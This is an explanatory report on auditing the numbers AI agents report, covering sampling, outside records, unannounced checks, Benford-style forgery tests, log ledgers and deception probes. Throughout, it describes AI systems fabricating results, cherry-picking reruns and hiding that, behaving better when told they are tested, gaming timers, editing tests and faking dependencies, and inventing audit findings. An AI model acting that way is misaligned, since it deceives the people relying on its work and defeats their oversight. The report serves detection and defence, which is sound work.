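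The checker must choose the items at random, without any influence from the agent. The exception is a headline result that a reader will act on. The reader should always have someone check that result and use random sampling for the rest.

### Clustered errors

False numbers often come in groups. An agent that fills one missing file with random values may produce a whole table of false results.

This doesn't weaken a sample of individual numbers drawn from the whole report, because each number drawn still has a 5% chance of being wrong. But checkers may prefer to sample whole tables, since they then have to find and understand the data for each table only once, and this can make the sample much weaker.

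Suppose an agent's report has 100 tables with 20 numbers each, and every number in five of the tables is false. A checker who examines three randomly chosen tables has looked at 60 numbers, more than the 59 in the calculation. But the chance that at least one of the three tables is false is

1 − (95 × 94 × 93) / (100 × 99 × 98) = 14%.

She would have to examine 45 tables, or 900 numbers, for a 95% chance of finding an error. Clustering reduces the chance of detection less when the false numbers are spread over more tables. If 20 tables each contained five false numbers, the overall error rate would be the same, and she would have a 49% chance of finding an error by examining three tables.

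It is therefore better to draw individual numbers from all over the report. If one is false, the checker should examine the rest of its table and anything else that used the same data.

The same applies to a collection of reports. A random sample of 59 numbers from 1,000 agent-written papers can show that few numbers in the collection are false, but most of the papers will have no numbers in the sample, and one of those papers could be entirely invented.

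### Outside confirmation

An auditor can also write to a customer and ask how much it owes the company. Under the international standard ISA 505, the auditor has to keep control of such requests by choosing whom to ask, sending the request herself and receiving the answer directly. If the company passed on the letters, it could change them. If nobody replies, she has to look for other evidence, such as a later payment.

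A bank statement serves the same purpose when an agent keeps the books. For an agent that runs experiments, the best outside source is often the computing provider, which usually records when each machine started and stopped and how much time it charged for. In the example of the 20 training runs, a provider's record of 6.7 hours would suggest that the agent's log is incomplete, while a record of 1.3 hours would make the claim much harder to defend.

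The checker must receive these records directly, as with the bank statement. They don't show what the machine calculated, though, so an agent could occupy a processor for 6.7 hours with a program that does nothing useful.

Other outside sources can confirm more specific claims. A data archive can show whether the agent downloaded a file, and a model provider can show how many requests it sent. If an agent claims to have tested a paid model on 10,000 questions but sent the provider only 300 requests, it must have put many questions into each request, reused old answers or failed to run the full test.

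A score can also come from outside the agent. Bespoke Labs runs a benchmark that scores agents on a hidden test and shows them only their results on a separate validation set. If an agent fits its solution too closely to the validation set, its validation score can rise while its hidden score falls. The agent can't misreport the hidden score as long as readers get it from the benchmark, but this safeguard covers only the result that the benchmark measures.

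### Unannounced checks

Employees who know which warehouse the auditor will visit can make sure its stock is in order. ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, therefore requires auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable. They might visit a different warehouse without notice or test small accounts that they normally skip.

Some evidence suggests that agents act differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that offered an improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when one added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

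This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But the difference for Fable 5.2 is large, and some of its cheating involved numbers. In other tests, it had said its solutions used slightly different values from those in its code. A model like this could therefore have a much lower error rate under an announced check than in ordinary work.

The simplest unannounced check of an experiment is to rerun part of it. After the agent has delivered its report, the checker picks a few runs at random and repeats them on a machine the agent can't reach. If 5 of 20 reported runs never happened, three random picks have a 60% chance of including at least one of them.

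Even then, the rerun may not expose the false result, because an invented accuracy can be close to the real one. If accuracy varies between genuine runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, two such runs will differ by more than 2.8 points about 5% of the time. An invented value within 2.8 points of the rerun's result would therefore look normal. If the program fixes its random seed, the checker can require a much closer match.

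A single rerun can expose a wildly wrong number, but it can't confirm that one method is slightly better than another. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared AI coding agents on one task. Detecting the effect of a better model took about 21 runs with each model, and telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113.

### Real results and missing runs

Most of these checks start with a number in the report and test whether it is right. An auditor also has to check whether the report leaves anything out, which is called testing for completeness. She starts with outside records, such as a list of shipments, and looks for each item in the books.

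*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors (GPUs) to invent a training technique that improved on a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared their results with those of SDPO, a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeatedly trained nearly identical models. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents then submitted the best result for each data set. Fable 5 wrote during its work that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of the metrics, and Sol's write-up did not mention them.

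Fable's technique did not actually improve performance. On a generous assessment, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. That figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye counted only the part within the task's scope and compared the two methods after similar training times. They are unsure whether the agents meant to cheat or were confused, although both recognized in their transcripts that the reruns would inflate their scores.

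Such scores would have passed tracing and recomputation, because real runs produced them. How much a score misleads readers depends on the number of attempts behind it. If a method's accuracy across runs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best run will exceed the average by the following amounts.

| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 points |
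| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

A method that is no better than a 75% baseline would therefore be expected to reach almost 79% in the best of 20 runs.

Choosing the best run separately for each data set makes this worse. Suppose the agent tests each of the 20 models on five data sets, and the scores vary independently. If it picks the model with the best average, that average will be about 1.7 points too high, because good and bad luck partly cancel out across data sets. If it picks the best model for each data set, the average of the chosen scores will be the full 3.7 points too high.

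To test for completeness, a checker starts from the provider's list of jobs and looks for each one in the report. If the report describes 400 GPU-hours of training and the provider charged for 3,000, the agent used 2,600 hours for something it left out. Much of that may have gone into failed runs and debugging, so the checker has to look at the jobs themselves. If many were nearly identical and the agent reported only the best one, that would be strong evidence of selection.

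Fresh runs can then show how large the effect is. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), agents searched for better settings for networks that solve a physics equation. The researchers retrained two of the winning configurations ten times each. One had achieved a lower error in the original search than in any of its ten retrainings. An ordinary run would be the best of eleven only 9% of the time, so the search likely selected a lucky run that overstated the improvement. Even so, both configurations reduced the error by a factor of more than 100 on average compared with the baseline.

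An agent's own notes don't reliably show which results were improvements. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs from two tasks, speeding up language model training and designing computer hardware. Of the results that agents considered improvements, only 16% in the first task and 29% in the second beat the best result so far. Agents may sometimes have meant an improvement over the previous attempt. But in the hardware task, their judgment was hardly informative, since 20% of the results they considered no improvement were also new bests.

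Agents can also select among analyses of the same data. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) had coding agents redo a study of employment and found that their p-values bunched just below 0.05. This happened mainly because the agents tried different versions of the analysis, such as counting all employees instead of only full-time ones. They chose among these versions based on both statistical significance and which options were sensible.

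If there is no real effect and an agent tries four independent analyses, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^4, or 19%. The chance would be smaller if the analyses used related measures of employment. A checker can learn almost nothing from one p-value of 0.04 about how many analyses the agent tried, but she can look for bunching just below 0.05 across many reports by the same agent. Without selection, there should be about as many values just below 0.05 as just above it. For a single report, she needs a record of every analysis the agent ran.

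### An auditor that invented its findings

All this checking takes time, and handing a stack of reports to a language model could save some of it. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works. They planted three errors in each of 150 published papers: a misspelled word, a word that reversed a claim's meaning and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

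| Test | Papers | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Small batches | 10 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Large batches | 48 | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |

Gemini reported no difficulty with the large batches. It returned a table of findings with page numbers and supposed quotations, but it had invented many of the errors listed, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster" that appear in none of the papers. It had apparently inferred what kind of error the researchers were looking for and made up more.

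Batch size alone is a poor explanation for the collapse, which Parekh and colleagues attribute to the larger workload. The large batches contained eight papers each, yet Gemini found 15 of the 21 errors in one small batch of seven. One extra paper is unlikely to make that much difference.

The researchers point out that the model may instead have failed to open many of the papers and written its findings without reading them, because they gave it web addresses rather than the papers' text. The results fit either explanation. The study also tested only one model, once per condition. It used planted words, so its percentages don't apply to false numbers. The Opus audit agent that did well on numerical errors had direct access to each paper and its data.

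Each finding should quote the text it objects to, so that a program can search the paper for the quotation and discard the finding if the quotation isn't there. This check takes little compute, but it doesn't reveal errors that the model missed.

The checker can estimate those by planting some false numbers before she hands over the reports. If the model finds 15 of 20, its catch rate for such errors is about 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 91%. The planted numbers should resemble the mistakes agents make, such as a baseline's score in the new method's row. In the tests with one paper or a small batch, Gemini found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 reversed claims. Those samples are too small to establish a difference, but a model that catches absurd phrases may still miss a plausible number in the wrong place.

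## Manipulators who adapt to the checks

Most of the catch rates so far come from false numbers that nobody designed to pass a check. An adaptive manipulator is a person or AI system that shapes false numbers to pass the checks it expects. For example, a bookkeeper who has read about Benford's law can make about 30% of the invented invoice amounts begin with 1.

Some manipulators know the tests and work around them on purpose. Adaptation can also happen without anyone intending to deceive. If training rewards a model whenever its output passes a check, the model gradually learns to produce whatever passes. A detector can also get worse without any adaptation, as TAB-AUDIT did when the fabricated papers came from a newer model.

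### Forging the first digit

Customs duties depend on the value a trader declares, so a dishonest trader has a reason to invent values and make them look normal. In *Robust inference under Benford's law*, Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025) ask how customs officers could catch a trader who knows about first-digit tests. They assume that the trader picks first digits that follow Benford's law and takes the later digits from somewhere else.

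Their model uses the significand, which is the number with its decimal point moved to just after the first digit. The significand of 3,720 is 3.72. A forged significand is

S = D(A) + F(B),

where D(A) is the first digit of a number A from a Benford distribution, and F(B) is what remains of the significand of an unrelated number B after subtracting its first digit. If A is 3,720 and B is 846, the forged significand is 3 + 0.46, or 3.46.

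The first digits of such data follow Benford's law exactly, so the ordinary chi-square test flags them no more often than genuine data. But in genuine Benford data, the later digits depend slightly on the first. Among numbers that begin with 1, the second digit is 0 in 13.8% of cases and 9 in 7.4%. Among numbers that begin with 9, the shares are 10.5% and 9.5%. The correlation between the first digit and the rest of the significand is about 0.056. In the forged data, this correlation is zero, even if B also follows Benford's law, because A and B are unrelated.

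This correlation is so weak that a test of it alone would need roughly 2,000 values for an even chance of detecting its absence, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The new tests get most of their power from the forger's later digits, which usually have the wrong distribution.

### Tests on the later digits

One of the new tests ignores the first digit and compares the rest of each significand with its expected distribution. In genuine Benford data, the share of values whose remainder is below u is

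Σ log10((d + u)/d), summed over d from 1 to 9.

For u = 0.5 this is 54.7%, but it would be 50% if a forger made all later digits equally likely. The test statistic is the largest such gap at any u. With 500 values, it must exceed 7.2 percentage points to be significant at the 1% level.

Another test adds up the significands that share a first digit. In Benford data these nine totals are equal on average, because fewer numbers begin with 9 but each is larger. Among 1,000 genuine values, each total is about 434. If the first digits followed Benford's law but the later digits were evenly spread, the numbers that begin with 1 would add up to about 452. Barabesi and colleagues subtract the first-digit chi-square from a statistic based on these totals to get a measure that depends mainly on the later digits. Their combined test uses whichever of the two tests gives the smaller p-value and corrects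 for having tried both.

The new tests were compared with older ones on simulated forgeries, always at a false-alarm rate of 1%. One older test works well against ordinary departures from Benford's law. But when the later digits came from four fairly extreme sources, it caught only 1.3% to 20.5% of the forged data sets, depending on the source and the number of values. With some less extreme sources, it did no better than flagging at random.

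| Source of the later digits | Earlier test, 500 values | Combined test, 200 values | Combined test, 500 values | Combined test, 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve of logarithms, middle 95% spanning a factor of about 3 | 1.7% | 74.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| All values equally likely | 3.9% | 19.1% | 55.9% | 89.7% |
| Bell curve of logarithms, middle 95% spanning a factor of about 10 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.9% | 18.4% |

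The combined test is a large improvement, but it is weak when the later digits come from data that nearly follow Benford's law. A forger could happen to use such digits without knowing about the new tests.

Rounding causes the opposite problem. When Barabesi and colleagues cut the values in data sets of 500 genuine Benford numbers to two significant digits, the combined test rejected practically every data set. With three digits, it rejected only 1.6%. They provide a version of the test that allows for rounding, which an auditor would need for many of the figures agents report.

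They then applied the tests to two traders whom customs investigators in an EU country considered suspicious. Trader A had 290 distinct values, and their first digits fitted Benford's law well (p ≈ 0.6), but the new tests all gave p-values below 0.01, one of them below 0.0001. Trader B had 2,298 values, a first-digit p-value of 0.58 and a combined p-value of 0.004.

Neither result establishes fraud, and Barabesi and colleagues say that lawful trading patterns could also explain them. The case against Trader B is weaker than its p-value suggests. As a rule of thumb, customs data tend to follow Benford's law when a trader deals in at least one distinct good for every five transactions. B had about one for every twenty. Genuine values from such a trader might also fail the test, although it is odd that B's first digits fit so well.

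When first digits fit Benford's law but later digits don't, that doesn't prove the manipulator adapted to the checks. Most of Diekmann's students produced this pattern when they made up regression coefficients, and nobody had told them to imitate the law.

### Data that follow Benford's law in every digit

A manipulator can avoid the problem with later digits by drawing complete values from a Benford distribution. Any digit test with a 1% false-alarm rate will then flag the fabricated data 1% of the time, the same rate as for genuine Benford data. The fit won't be suspiciously close either, because random draws scatter as much as real values do. Kazemitabar (2021), in *Double-Crossing Benford's Law*, generated fake income and expense entries that passed three standard Benford tests and had totals within about 5% of chosen targets.

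Better digit tests can catch careless forgers, but they can't establish whether a data set is genuine. Fake entries that pass the tests would still need invoices, customers and payments to support them.

### Clinical data sets made to look genuine

A table of patients is harder to fake than a list of amounts, because the values in each row have to be plausible together for one patient. *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025) reports 304 forensic tests on 12 data sets that GPT-4o produced for three fictional studies comparing treatments for eye diseases. Of these tests, 103 (34%) found signs of fabrication.

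| Notable flaw | Marks |
|---|---|
| Patients' names did not match their recorded gender | 12 |
| First visits fell on weekends | 12 |
| Study variables had almost no correlation | 12 |
| Ages were miscalculated | 9 |
| Last digits repeated too often | 7 |
| Distributions had suspicious shapes | 6 |
| Values were not uniform where they should have been | 4 |

Only 7 of the 103 marks concerned last digits. Many of the others were contradictions that a doctor or clerk could spot without statistics.

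The researchers then gave a custom version of GPT-4o detailed instructions based on these findings and had it make 12 more data sets. The 304 tests found only 14 marks (4.6%), and 4 of the 12 data sets passed as authentic. The other eight still had suspicious distributions or different problems.

Fourteen marks may be no more than genuine data would produce. If every test had a false-alarm rate of 5%, 304 tests on genuine data would raise about 15 marks. Some of the checks should rarely fail on real patients' data, though, so the expected number is probably lower. The pass rate is also uncertain, since 4 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 10% to 65%.

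The study shows how quickly a manipulator can respond to a check after seeing its results. Its main limitation is that the same team chose the tests and wrote the instructions, so tests the team had not thought of might still have exposed the refined data.

Flaws in an earlier data set, made with GPT-4, suggest what such tests could look for. Wjst, who later co-authored the study, reported seven in the blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* after running a quick script. Some were the same, such as mismatched names and weekend surgery. But he also noticed that many patients were exactly 17 years old, that one measure of eyesight took only five different values, and that no values were missing, which almost never happens in a real trial.

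Human forgers have often failed to fabricate convincing patient-level data. The review *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* analyzed individual patient data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44% of them. Asking for raw data will probably catch fewer forgers as language models improve. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, GPT-4o used summary statistics from a real surgical dataset to invent patients whose data closely matched it.

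### Training that rewards passing a check

Reinforcement learning runs a model many times and strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. If the scoring program has a loophole, the model can learn to use it.

The clearest example that involves reported results is *CUDA-L1* (2025), which trained a model to make programs for graphics processors run faster and rewarded it for the measured speedup. The timer covered only the processor's main queue of work, and 82 of 250 programs (33%) moved work to other queues, so the timer stopped before that work finished. The overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. After the researchers fixed the timer and closed other loopholes, the final system's average speedup was 3.12-fold.

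Tracing would not have caught this, because the timer really had recorded those speeds, and repeating the measurement with the same timer would have confirmed them. Putting the timer out of the model's reach, as ForgeStencil does, would not have helped either, because the model had found work that an intact timer didn't measure. Other agents do tamper with the timer. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of similar programs, checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) as exploits, and 134 of these had replaced timing functions to report lower runtimes.

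A model can also learn to invent the evidence for its answer. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to look facts up in a database. Under one training method, the model began to write the database's replies itself. One invented reply listed Barack Obama and Albert Einstein among the directors of the film *Inception*. The critic, a second model that estimated how much reward each output would earn, could not distinguish these replies from real ones.

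Feedback can have a similar effect without changing the model. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an agent that extends existing papers and revises its drafts after comments from an AI reviewer. When the reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes, the writing agent often made them up, and the review score then rose. On one topic, the researchers found more false numbers and claims in the papers that scored 6.25 and 6.50 than in the one they selected, which scored 6.

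Anyone who keeps the highest-scoring draft may therefore be selecting for invented results. Telling the agent not to invent data was not enough. Giving it a clear, detailed summary of the experiments it had run helped more, but some papers still described side experiments that never took place.

### When invention pays

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out when training will teach a model to bluff. In one of its tasks, a model judges whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must name an input on which the program fails, and it earns a reward r only if a test confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns b without any check, so it can bluff by calling a buggy program correct and always earn b.

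If the model finds a working input a share p of the time, an honest attempt earns pr on average. The simplest prediction is that honesty survives when

pr / b > 1.

In seven sets of experiments, no run above this threshold ended with a model that nearly always bluffed. Below it, many runs did, unless training improved the model's success rate quickly enough to push the ratio above 1. Rewarding honesty too heavily caused a different problem. At a ratio of 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. These were small models that gave verdicts, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to agents that report numbers.

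The same reasoning suggests how often a check must catch an agent's invented results. Suppose an agent earns one point for any result that passes, its experiments succeed a share p of the time, and the check catches a share c of invented results. Honest work earns p on average and inventing results earns 1 − c, so inventing them earns more whenever c is below 1 − p. The check must therefore catch more than 40% of invented results if 60% of the experiments succeed, and more than 90% if only 10% succeed.

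A penalty for each invention caught would lower these requirements, and false alarms on honest results would raise them. The calculation also treats the catch rate as fixed, although training will favor the inventions that the check misses. Recomputation did well in the PaperAnchor experiments, but nobody had trained the agents to get past it. No published experiment seems to have trained an agent against tracing or recomputation and then measured the catch rate again.

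Loopholes don't always spread during training. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes that a loophole spreads only if the model can stumble on its trigger. In one experiment, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when a checker wrongly rewarded the trigger "python". The model didn't learn a loophole that worked only half the time, because it was not worth exploiting. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a model with an ordinary set of programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. The reward that went to wrong programs stayed about the same throughout training.

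Showing that a reward caused a particular habit is also hard. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. A simple scoring model based only on surface features of the citations scored the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because those answers cited more sources. One would expect this if training had rewarded answers that look well supported.

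But the trained models may have been better at following instructions, including requests for sources they didn't have. Fabrication also didn't rise most where Naboulsi had predicted the strongest incentive for it. He answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven", and settling it would require changing the reward during training. An auditor who finds an invented number likewise can't infer from it what the model's training rewarded.

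### What a manipulator has to control

Checks differ in how much a manipulator must control in order to pass them.

| Check | What the manipulator must control | Difficulty for an agent that writes code |
|---|---|---|
| Digit tests | The digits | Very low |
| Arithmetic checks, and comparing text with tables | The whole document | Low |
| Tracing and recomputation | The data, code, logs and result files | Low if the agent created them, higher if it received protected data |
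| Bank statements, providers' records, hidden test scores and reruns by the checker | Records or measurements in other people's hands | High |

Analytical review can belong in any of the last three rows, depending on where the checker's estimate comes from. All of these checks are harder to pass when they are unannounced.

The third row may look stronger than it is. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) gave agents software that needed a package they had no legitimate way of getting. The tests could pass only if an agent faked the package or changed the tests. One agent faked the package in all 16 runs that had no rule against it, and in 15 of the 24 runs that had such a rule. In a separate case, an agent that lacked a secret key invented one, built a package that returned it, and changed the expected value in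 the test to match. The three files agreed with each other, and the test passed.

The agent was trying to pass a test and could edit everything the test depended on; no fraudster was involved. The best remedy was to give it a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. With both in place, a simple agent that Matter built for the purpose did not cheat in any of 16 runs.

Rules appeared more effective in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). Its research agents rarely cheated after an explicit ban, though the few cases included fabrication and picking favorable random seeds. The results may differ because Matter's tasks had no honest solution.

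### Who writes the log

A log of the agent's steps can show how it produced its files if the log is accurate. The harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer, usually writes this log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

A common safeguard is a cryptographic seal, a code calculated from the log that stops matching if someone edits the log later. In tests, a harness was set to leave out replies or add invented ones as it wrote the log. All 28 false logs passed the seal check, because nobody had changed them after they were written.

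They also tested whether a careful reader could notice alterations, and compared this with using a ledger, kept outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model.

| Method | Altered logs flagged | Genuine logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three human readers | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the outside ledger | 64 of 66 (97%) | 0 of 84 |

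The last row comes from a different set of runs, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but that can't explain such a large gap. The ledger also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had left out some of the model's replies in 19 of 28 runs, even though no one had tampered with it.

The ledger records what the agent did, but it doesn't show whether the agent was right to do it. If an agent writes a script that generates random measurements, the ledger will contain the script, but somebody still has to read it.

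### Whether more records make forgery harder

Auditors often argue that a lie gets harder to maintain with every record it has to match. A bookkeeper who invents a sale needs an invoice, an order, a delivery note and a ledger entry that all agree. Four documents have 6 pairs that could conflict, and ten documents have 45. Someone who forges them by hand will eventually get a date or an amount wrong.

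An agent can write one script that fills in ten documents from the same invented sale, so the documents agree automatically. Adding an eleventh takes a few more lines of code. Requiring more records to agree therefore doesn't make fabrication much harder when the agent writes the records itself. The same is true of invented research data, like the simulated survey that passed every arithmetic check.

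Extra files can still help if the agent makes a mistake. The scripted short-circuit data obeyed Ohm's law far too exactly, and a checker could see this only because the data contained voltage, current and resistance. But a manipulator can correct such a flaw after learning about it, as the refined clinical data sets suggest.

The claim does hold for records that other people write. If the invented sale was for $4,200, the bank statement must show a payment of $4,200. The agent can't add one by writing code, so it would need a real payment, access to the bank's systems or an accomplice. An agent that claims 400 hours of computing needs a provider's bill for 400 hours. It could run a useless program for that long, but the deception would use as much computing as the real experiment.

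That removes the motive for an agent that wants to save work, but not for one that wants a better result. An agent could run the real experiment for 400 hours, get a disappointing accuracy and report a higher one, and the bill would still match the hours it reported. To catch this, the checker needs an outside record of the accuracy itself, such as a score on a hidden test.

The value of an outside record also depends on who supplied the information. Wjst points out that a fake trial would have no entry in a study registry. But registries mostly contain what researchers submit, so a forger who plans ahead could register the trial first. The hospital's own appointment list would be much harder to fake.

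Judging a number by how many records support it can give a false sense of security. Suppose three checks each miss half of all false numbers. If their misses are independent, only one false number in eight gets past all three. But if all three checks use files that the same script wrote, a false number that passes one will probably pass the others, and up to half can get through. A single bank statement or hidden test score can be better evidence than any number of additional files from the agent.

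## Detection from inside the model, and how it compares

The checks so far examine what an agent produced or what somebody else recorded. Someone with access to the model can also examine how it produced a number. In model-internal detection, they assess a statement using the model's activations, output probabilities or written reasoning. Developers can also train a model to report its own misconduct.

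These methods look for internal signs that a model is uncertain about what it writes or represents it as false, while an auditor checks whether evidence supports the number. The two approaches sometimes give opposite answers because a model can have high confidence in a wrong number or low confidence in a right one.

### Linear probes

A language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in every layer of its network. A linear probe is a simple classifier that converts the activations from one layer into a probability:

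p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To train a probe, researchers collect statements they know to be honest or deceptive, record the activations, and adjust w and b until the deceptive statements get high values of p. The probe then scores new text, and the user decides how high a score must be to count as a warning.

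Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). For one probe, described in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), they added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" after the model's answer, filled in "No" as the reply, and applied the probe to the activations at that point. It separated deceptive answers from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

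### Uncertainty measures

The simplest uncertainty measure is the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. If it wrote "84.7%" but assigned the 7 a probability of only 20%, it could easily have written another digit. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens.

Semantic entropy compares whole answers. The checker asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy, as *HalluScan* (2026) defines it, is

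H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

Suppose a checker asks an agent ten times what accuracy its method reached. Seven answers give 84.7% (some write it as 0.847), two give 82.1% and one gives 90%. The semantic entropy is 0.80, on a scale from 0 if all ten agreed to 2.30 if all ten differed.

Another measure, P(True), is computed by showing the model its own answer and asking whether that answer is correct. The score compares the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False".

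Low uncertainty doesn't mean a number has a source, since a model can give one number a probability close to 1 even when it is supposed to pick at random.

### Tests on names and dates

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations. They asked models thousands of questions that called for detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date in the answers and labeled it as supported or not. The probe scores every token as the model writes, and each name or date gets its highest token score. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also adds a small set of trained weights to the model.

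The table gives the catch rates for Llama-3.3-70B at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 24% | 50% | 43% |
| Token entropy | 30% | 24% | 55% | 32% |
| Semantic entropy | 39% | 26% | 55% | 40% |
| Linear probe | 65% | 65% | 86% | 69% |
| LoRA probe | 72% | 71% | 95% | 65% |

The probes clearly beat the uncertainty measures on long answers, which resemble an agent's report more than trivia answers do. But with a false-alarm rate of 10%, only about one in five of the linear probe's flags would be right if 4% of the numbers in a report were false, as in the PaperAnchor sample.

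The rates are also approximate, because the labels contain mistakes. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, their labeling procedure found 729 of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

Such a probe may not do as well on experimental results. A model may have read the date of a famous treaty hundreds of times during training, but an accuracy that a script measured an hour ago appears in no training text. The model therefore has no stored knowledge that could contradict a false value. Obeso and colleagues also warn that many false statements connect real things in the wrong way, which leaves no invented item to detect. For example, a table might list a baseline's score in the new method's row.

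### Tests on financial figures

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) is the closest test on numbers. Three small models read excerpts from company filings and worked out figures such as a growth rate or a share of total sales. Wang knew the correct answers to about 6,100 questions. He had each model answer eight more times, and called an answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it.

A checker could simply flag every answer that is not confident. From Wang's counts, this rule would have the following results.

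| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 50% |

The rule misses most of Qwen's mistakes because Qwen usually repeats them. It catches nearly all of Llama's, but only because Llama's answers are so often uncertain, including half of the correct ones.

A linear probe did somewhat better than P(True) for Qwen. A reviewer who checked the 20% of answers that the probe ranked as most suspicious would find 45% of the errors, compared with 37% for P(True) and 20% for random picks. Since 30% of all answers were wrong, the probe's false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers it flags) would be about 9%.

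The probe's main advantage is on confident answers, where its AUROC was 0.70 to 0.77 across the three models, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best single uncertainty measure. However, a probe trained on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing about finance, still reached 0.63 by picking up surface features of the text, so only part of the original probe's lead over guessing reflects what the model has learned.

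Much of the probe's information was also available before the model began to answer. For Qwen's confident answers, a probe given only the question reached 0.73, against 0.77 for the full probe. The full probe seems to detect mainly the kinds of questions that the model gets wrong. That helps a reviewer choose what to check, but it doesn't show that a particular number is false.

Some wrong answers left out a figure the calculation needed, for example because the model used another row or year. These errors are the closest in the study to misattribution, and the probe detected them with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. So using the wrong row can leave some trace in the activations, even when the model repeats its answer eight times.

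The probes also need retraining for each kind of task. When Wang trained them on one set of financial questions and tested them on another, the AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16. The models had 8 or 9 billion parameters and used no tools, so the results may not carry over to large agents.

### Lies that a probe was not trained on

Using a probe on a different kind of lie from the one it was trained on causes bigger problems. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on four kinds of lie told by a model with 24 billion parameters. The table compares the AUROC of a standard linear probe trained on other kinds of lie with that of a probe trained on the same kind.

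| The model lies about | Lies flagged | AUROC | AUROC after training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a human or an AI | 99% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 10% | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 76% | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0% | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that the activations contain a usable signal for each kind of lie, but that signal differs between kinds. An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies 87% of the time, which is far worse than guessing. The 76% in the third row is not a success either, because an AUROC of 0.31 implies that the probe also flagged more than half of the honest answers.

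Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the reason. They built test questions in which the truth conflicted with something else a probe might have learned to detect. In one test, the model had to calculate 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in the wrong format, as "(13)", and the incorrect answer appeared in the required format, as "[11]". A probe that had learned to detect violated instructions instead of falsehood would flag the correct answer.

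Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of three such tests. This matters because an agent that fills every cell of a required results table with invented numbers is, in a sense, following instructions. But von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe that passed all three, so better training data seem to help.

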